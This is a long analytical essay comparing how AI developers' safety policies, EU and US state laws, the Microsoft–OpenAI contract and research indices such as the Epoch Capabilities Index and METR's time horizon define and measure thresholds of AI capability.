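Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both address the danger of AI that improves itself, but they set different amounts of acceleration as the trigger for the strictest measures. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but be far from the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. A regulator told that two companies had both "reached the self-improvement threshold" would learn little about how much either company's progress had accelerated.

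In November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a model is safe. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Google DeepMind's framework already called for a safety case before the company released a model that had reached a critical level. With a safety case, a developer doesn't need to decide exactly where a model stands. If it can't tell whether the model could help make a weapon, it has to show that the safeguards would work even if the model could. The safety case also covers the model's first use inside the company, because a great deal can go wrong before any customer is involved.

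### When hacking ability ran ahead

In February 2026, OpenAI treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Like Anthropic with biology, it did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It rated the same model below High for self-improvement. Because OpenAI rated each ability separately, it could add safeguards against hacking without deciding how advanced the model was overall.

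If companies had given each model a single overall level, basing it on the model's strongest ability would have meant applying every precaution for bioweapons and runaway AI research to a model skilled only at hacking, while basing it on the weakest ability would have meant applying none. Morris and colleagues' capability floor is a reasonable way to define AGI, but it would be a dangerous way to decide when to add safeguards.

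Anthropic also had separate thresholds, but none for hacking. Its earlier policies listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, and version 3.0 removed them. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal, but suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Six weeks later, in April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Version 3.1 of the policy, which had taken effect a few days earlier, had no threshold for hacking, so this unusually cautious decision came from the company's own judgment.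 The company judged well in this case, but one under more commercial pressure might have decided differently.

### Which failures come from stage thinking

To identify the effects of stage thinking, one can imagine that a company had scored each ability separately on a continuous scale from the start, and consider which of its problems would remain.

| Failure | Main cause | Would it remain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
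| ASL-3 joined weapons and autonomy | stage thinking | no |
| Nobody could tell whether a model had crossed in biology | weak tests, and a sharp line through a gradual ability | partly |
| Anthropic had no threshold for hacking | an incomplete list of dangers | yes |
| Anthropic noticed faster progress late | slow measurement | yes |
| Anthropic made the strictest safeguards into industry recommendations | competition | yes |
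| Companies had a reason not to declare a crossing | competition, and a sudden jump in duties | partly |

The biology case is mixed because better tests would measure how much AI helps, but even a perfect test would not settle how much help is significant. The policy covers AI that can "significantly help" people make weapons. If a trial showed that AI raised an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 3%, people could still disagree about whether that increase was significant.

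The largest retreat was Anthropic's decision to give up its implied promise to pause, which it made mainly because rivals might not pause as well. That reason would apply equally if Anthropic measured danger on a continuous scale. Ambiguous thresholds made the retreat easier to justify, but clear ones would not have removed the competitive pressure behind it.

### What a threshold does that a report cannot

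The best defence of thresholds is that they make a company choose its precautions before it knows how burdensome they will be. Anthropic says its old policy forced it to build increasingly accurate classifiers for dangerous biology, because the company had treated them as a condition of releasing stronger models. Without a deadline, it could easily have put off this work.

Precise rules also make failures easier to identify. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. The lapse was trivial, but the company could recognise it only because the policy set a specific deadline. The same rule shows a drawback of precision. Anthropic found that the short interval made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months.

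When companies publish their thresholds, outsiders can compare versions and see what changed. Anthropic removed the threshold for entry-level research two weeks after calling it hard to rule out. In May 2025, shortly before its ASL-3 security standard first took effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It gave reasons that readers can judge for themselves, including that few employees would be able to steal a model.

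In the risk reports introduced with version 3.0, Anthropic must explain every three to six months how its models' abilities, the likely threats and its safeguards fit together. It must also acknowledge high risk even where competitors are no safer. A report can therefore cover a model that is strong at hacking but mediocre at biology, or a danger for which nobody wrote a threshold. But the company decides how to weigh the evidence, which Williams and Freund describe as grading its own homework.

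The accompanying list of safety goals works similarly. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough to be useful, but Anthropic itself chose it, ran the comparison and announced the result.

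Outside review can correct some of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning better than its facts.

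A stated threshold is still worth having because it gives people something definite to argue about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same report, is an example. Anthropic had reported that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted report implied 1.97. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

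The same dispute shows the weakness of a single threshold. No one can measure AI progress accurately enough to distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2, and the danger is practically identical at both. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties, though the company hasn't yet done this for AI research. If better logging began at a speed-up of 1.25, stronger security at 1.5 and outside review at 1.75, a small error near any of these thresholds would delay one precaution instead of all of them. Declaring a threshold crossed would also burden the company less, so it would have less incentive to conclude that it had fallen just short.

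## Triggers in laws and contracts: training compute, revenue and declared AGI

A legal threshold needs to be one that developers can apply before they start training and officials can check independently, whereas a company can test a finished model for months before deciding whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department has to consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

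Tests of dangerous abilities do badly by these standards, because they need a finished model and agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal framework for relying on measurements that don't exist yet, including those of self-improvement and loss of control. The framework leaves CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to develop the methods later with the companies it is supposed to measure.

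### How training compute came to stand for ability

Legislators turned instead to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute grows. A developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the same threshold.

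The usual estimate is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Three hypothetical models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, show where the legal thresholds fall.

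| Parameters | Training compute | EU line (10²⁵) | California and New York line (10²⁶) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | below | below |
| 200 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | above | below |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | above | above |

The smallest model would cross the EU's training-compute threshold if its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, although users would hardly notice the difference.

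The formula is also easy to misapply to models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Only those 37 billion count, so its training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion would wrongly give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model above the EU line instead of below it.

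### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

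The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose. Its provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has described the 10²⁵ threshold as under review, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still contains it.

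California bases developers' duties on both training compute and revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses capability thresholds, so compute and revenue only determine which companies must define them.

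New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same two tests. The original version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

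| Law | Compute test | Who has the fullest duties | A model below the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | every provider of a model with systemic risk | the Commission can still designate it |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | developers with revenue above $500 million | outside the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | developers with revenue above $500 million | outside the definition |

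Revenue is easy to check, and the test spares small companies paperwork they may not be able to afford. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that has raised billions and sells nothing could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a safety framework. The test also lags. A frontier developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 won't count as a large developer until January 2028, and some AI companies' revenues and models change a lot in a year.

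### What the count misses

Training compute leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. With ARC Prize's standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high at maximum reasoning effort as at low effort. The 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof also used computation of this kind, none of which counts towards a legal threshold. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding substantial gains from such computation and from further training after the initial phase. Xavier concludes that rules tied only to training scale are probably incomplete. The American laws do count the further training.

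Even when a law counts all training, a strong model can stay below the compute threshold. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by giving DeepSeek-V3 comparatively little extra training. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. By the usual estimate, R1's total training used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption.

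Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, widens the gap. DeepSeek distilled R1 into an existing 32-billion-parameter model using about 800,000 examples, and the smaller model scored 72.6% on the same contest. When DeepSeek trained that existing model by trial and error, without R1's answers, the model scored only 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one training pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

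The EU's guidelines partly close this gap by counting the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used to distil it. This works best when one company trains both models, because a company that distils a rival's model usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the definitions in the amended law include no such test. California's law doesn't explicitly cover distilled models either.

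Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of effective compute, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth of the compute after about two years and one month. A 2028 model could then fall outside California's law despite being as capable as one the law would have covered in 2026.

Specialised models are another gap. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and has 40 billion parameters, so its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That year, researchers used Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses are harmless to people, but the ability to design viruses is clearly relevant to biological weapons. California's law might not cover such a model even if it were trained with more compute, because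 the law applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general output. Biden's order had addressed this by setting a separate threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### A first filter or a measure of risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers such thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed thresholds rely on predicting which abilities appear at which scale more accurately than anyone can. She would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

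Heim and Koessler (2024) accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend it as a first filter for selecting models for closer inspection, but not as a way to decide what safeguards those models need. They consider compute the best filter available because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

The reply works well for harmless models above the line, whose developers lose some time on reports and tests, but less well for dangerous models below it, because nobody inspects them and corrects the mistake. The Commission's power to designate a model helps if somebody alerts the Commission to that model. California has no equivalent power, and its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

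Compute thresholds also need updating, but their two purposes call for opposite changes. If the aim is to cover the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute. If the aim is to cover every model that could help someone make a weapon, it should fall as algorithms improve. The AI Act's recital, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for adjustments to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if regulators want to keep the number of covered models manageable. California is clearer, because it asks its Department of Technology for a definition that covers models at the frontier. Such a threshold is a sensible way to choose which companies must report, but it does not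 stop older abilities from spreading through cheaper models.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, one of the most valuable in the industry, used AGI as a trigger. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition was too vague for a contract, as the disagreements over GPT-6 Astra later confirmed, and the companies tried several replacements.

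| Agreement | How to establish that AGI exists | What would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, as The Information reported | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
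| April 2026 | no test | nothing |

The profit test was less objective than it looks, because it measured what customers would pay as much as what the AI could do. It also referred to the ability to generate profits, so company accounts alone might not have settled a dispute. The expert panel brought in people without a direct stake, which mattered because OpenAI had a financial reason to find that AGI had arrived and Microsoft had one to find that it hadn't.

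The October 2025 agreement already relied less on a single trigger. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came first, and that its rights to research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. The agreement also used compute thresholds where it could not rely on a definition. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to thresholds well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

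In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they replaced the agreement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes this phrase to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. The payments were therefore unaffected when OpenAI's president said in September that he personally thought AGI had arrived.

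Fixed dates suited the companies because they mainly needed to know who would pay whom and for how long. A safety law can't switch to fixed dates in the same way, because nobody knows when a dangerous ability will appear.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some proposals set the boundary at the most advanced stage of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all people on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building such AI and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely.

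This states clearly enough what to avoid, but it comes too late as a legal test, because an inspector can confirm that a system is superintelligent only after someone has built it. Stricter definitions delay confirmation further. A direct test of Genewein and colleagues' definition, which compares AI with experts who work for ten years, would take a decade.

A workable ban therefore needs an earlier threshold that officials can check. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and track the chips needed for them. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because such algorithms would otherwise make the limit less effective every year.

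With this safety margin, the agreement would prohibit new training runs of a size that was already routine by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used more than three times the limit. Supporters can reply that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, and that a limit set too high would fail completely. People who think superintelligence is far away, or needs more than compute, will find such a strict limit hard to justify.

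### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

Another approach is to regulate speed. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed. They argue that pacing in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

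The proposed SAFE AI Act includes a version of this idea. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a minimum that states could exceed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a later discussion draft would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. They consider the bill stronger than two rivals, one of which would require approval before each release of an advanced model, while the other sets no binding federal safety standards.

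A speed limit on AI progress has an advantage over a ban on superintelligence, because nobody has to decide where superintelligence begins. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year, and a dangerous ability will appear at some unknown score. Limiting growth to 7.5 points a year doubles the time until the ability appears, whether it is 15 points away or 60.

The speed of progress is hard to measure. METR's analysis of Anthropic's index put the company's recent progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. If the legal limit were 1.5 times the earlier pace, the same data could show that Anthropic had complied or that it had far exceeded the limit. A company could also hold down its score on a known index while improving abilities that the index doesn't measure.

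Limits on inputs are easier to check but leave more room for progress. If CAISI capped only the growth of training compute, a company whose AI found better algorithms fast enough could double its pace of progress without breaking the limit.

The draft addresses this by also letting CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI effectively ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule concerns how a company works rather than how capable its models are. The government evaluators the bill would place inside companies could observe that directly, but they would still need to agree on what makes oversight meaningful.

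The bill's timetable is a more immediate problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will be able to take over AI research before then.

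## Continuous and many-sided measures of capability

A regulator who wants to limit how fast AI improves, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, needs a measure that rises gradually as AI gets better. Researchers have built several. Some give each model a single score, others score its abilities separately, and others track how much work AI does or how much faster people work with it. None requires anyone to decide which stage AI has reached, but each involves choices that affect the result.

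### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Models from different years have often been tested on different benchmarks, so a simple average would not compare them fairly. Epoch AI uses item-response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. This method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability.

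x = slope × (capability − difficulty)

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

An invented example shows how this connects models that have no test in common. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
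| --- | --- | --- |
| A, from 2023 | 50% | not taken |
| B, from 2024 | 73% | 27% |
| C, from 2026 | not taken | 73% |

Model A's capability equals the difficulty of the easy test. B's 73% on the easy test means that x is 1, so B is 10 points above that test. B's 27% on the hard test means that x is −1, so the hard test is 10 points above B. C is 10 points above the hard test, and therefore 30 points above A. The formula also gives the scores missing from the table. A should score about 12% on the hard test, and C about 95% on the easy one.

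The comparison between A and C is only as reliable as the link through B. If B scored 88% on the easy test because its developer had trained it on the questions, C's calculated lead over A would be 40 points. The real index has many links, so one bad score distorts it less, but the error could be large if most developers trained their models for the same popular tests.

Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks on the scale. Adding 100 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every gap and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. Its zero is arbitrary, so a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80.

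A forecaster can use the index to predict a model's score on a test it hasn't been run on, or extend the trend in the best scores to predict how capable future models will be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, also uses it to estimate how fast algorithms improve and to detect accelerations like the one in 2024.

These uses require a steady supply of harder tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that detects changes in capability only near the benchmark's level of difficulty. At a slope of 0.1, one extra point of capability raises a score of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a score of 95% by only 0.5, which is easy to lose in noise. A test with both easy and hard questions covers a wider range of models but has fewer questions at each level, so it measures each model less precisely.

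*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI has switched to a Bayesian version of the model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Small differences in score still deserve little weight. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) compared the leading models and reported 166 points for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By October, Fable 5.1's published score had risen to 166, a change as large as Astra's original lead (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

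### What one index leaves out

Lee also calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A software company that chose its model by the overall index would have picked the one that was weaker at software. The index is still more useful to that company than a stage, since both models would presumably be at the same stage.

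Highly specialised models may score low on the index no matter how good they are in their own field. This matters for safety because a model that could design dangerous viruses but do little else might not stand out.

People fit on the scale less well than models do. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and objects to the single axis because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. No single difficulty works for such a test, since a low one predicts that AI will pass and a high one predicts that people will fail. The paper proposes giving every model and person four abilities instead of one, but this requires estimating many more numbers from the same scores.

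A high index score also doesn't guarantee good work. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate those jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test in which neither of these two models, though at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

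### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses almost the same formula but takes a task's difficulty from people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

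x = slope × log₂(50% horizon ÷ human time)

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from two to four. When the human time equals the 50% horizon, x is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so x is ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task length is four hours halved 2.3 times, or about 48 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows.

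| Chance of success | Human time for the task |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 20 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 71 seconds |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, implying a slope of 0.56. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The last row of the table is calculated from the curve, and nobody has measured it.

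The percentages are also easy to misread. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user gains little from retrying a task that GPT-5 always fails, even though the average success rate makes its chances look good.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives the January estimates, except for Opus 4.6. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its method, so its current values may differ somewhat.

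| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

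In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new collection with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The forecast depends heavily on the period used to fit the trend. In version 1.1, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Extending these trends for one year multiplies the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17 respectively.

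The mix of tasks also affects the measured trend. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old collection of tasks and 61 times as long on the new one, because GPT-4's estimate fell and GPT-5's rose. This is why the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new collection better, but believes it measures a slightly different trend.

Errors in the human times distort the trend less. If every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual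 workers would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, METR's estimates for the hard tasks would be too short if it had given those tasks to its best people.

A more basic problem is that the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems instead of assuming its form. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold gains. Part of an apparent burst of progress may come from models passing through this range.

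### Where the horizon stops working

METR's task collection has too few long tasks. In version 1.1, only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The rest have estimated times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says leading models already did so well that the collection was nearly saturated. Without enough long tasks that a model fails, nobody can tell at what task length its chance of success falls to 50%.

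The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) does not take the central estimate literally. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR describes all measurements above 16 hours from this collection as unreliable. The longer tasks added in November help, but most of their human times are also estimates.

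METR also warns against reading the horizon as a measure of employable skill. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. When METR judged answers as a whole instead of using automatic checks, AI performance dropped substantially.

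Time horizons in other fields show similar exponential growth, but their lengths differ widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the horizon doubled about every five months, although AI models estimated how long the tasks would take humans. For real tasks inside AI companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

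Some work doesn't fit the method at all. In November's tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at evaluation design, where METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR can't extend a trend as it does for programming, because it has so few tasks of this kind and no automatic way to check them.

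### Scoring tasks and models on the same abilities

A capability profile can forecast success on a particular task if it also describes what the task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales. Most cover a kind of thinking or knowledge, such as logical reasoning, natural science or understanding other people's minds. In *Scales++* (2025), which applies 16 of them, the language model GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale, following a written rubric.

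Researchers then give an AI model many rated tasks and measure how its success rate falls as each demand rises. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In this invented example, the model scores high on reasoning and low on understanding people.

| Scale | Model's ability | Demand of checking a physics proof | Demand of settling a family quarrel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
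| Logical reasoning | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Natural science | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The model will probably complete the proof but fail the family task. A forecaster could not predict this difference from an overall score, and one who relied on how hard the tasks are for humans would probably predict the opposite.

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues train an "assessor", a separate program that learns from past results which combinations of demands a model can handle. It can predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly, even if the question comes from a new benchmark. They report that its predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Judging that figure also requires knowing the model's success rate, because if a model answers 85% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 85% of the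 time.

The ratings also help explain what a benchmark tests. A supposed test of reasoning might mostly require factual knowledge, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of reasoning ability. Unlike the jaggedness index, the scales don't depend on the scores of a human comparison group, so a model's level doesn't change when researchers choose a different group.

The method relies on one AI model to rate the tasks, so a mistake in its ratings will carry over into every profile. The top rating is also a problem for the newest models, because a difficult exam question and the Riemann hypothesis could both get a 5 for reasoning unless researchers extend the rubrics. The ratings come from ordinary benchmark questions, so they may not predict how a model handles a project that lasts several days, where keeping track of earlier decisions matters as much as any single step.

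### Tracking the floor and the peaks together

Morris and colleagues propose tracking both the floor of a capability profile and the peaks above it over time. When abilities are uneven, a forecaster who extrapolates only from the floor would miss a sudden peak in hacking or virology.

A rising floor is also a warning sign. An attack with a biological weapon requires planning and practical knowledge as well as biology, so a system with one outstanding skill may be unable to carry it out. Morris and colleagues expect a rising floor to make such plans more feasible and new dangerous peaks more likely. They also suggest that very uneven AI may mostly complement workers, who fill its gaps, while more even AI might have little effect on jobs until it costs less than human workers, and then quickly replace many of them. They haven't tested these hypotheses in the paper.

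The result depends on which abilities are on the list. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list:

- **Cognitive abilities**, such as memory and reasoning. Ten or twenty cover the field, but it is unclear how well they predict practical work, and a list based on human minds may omit abilities that people don't have.
- **Practical skills**, such as coding or persuasion. These are easier for users to understand, but an American database has 232 work activities and a European one about 14,000 skills.
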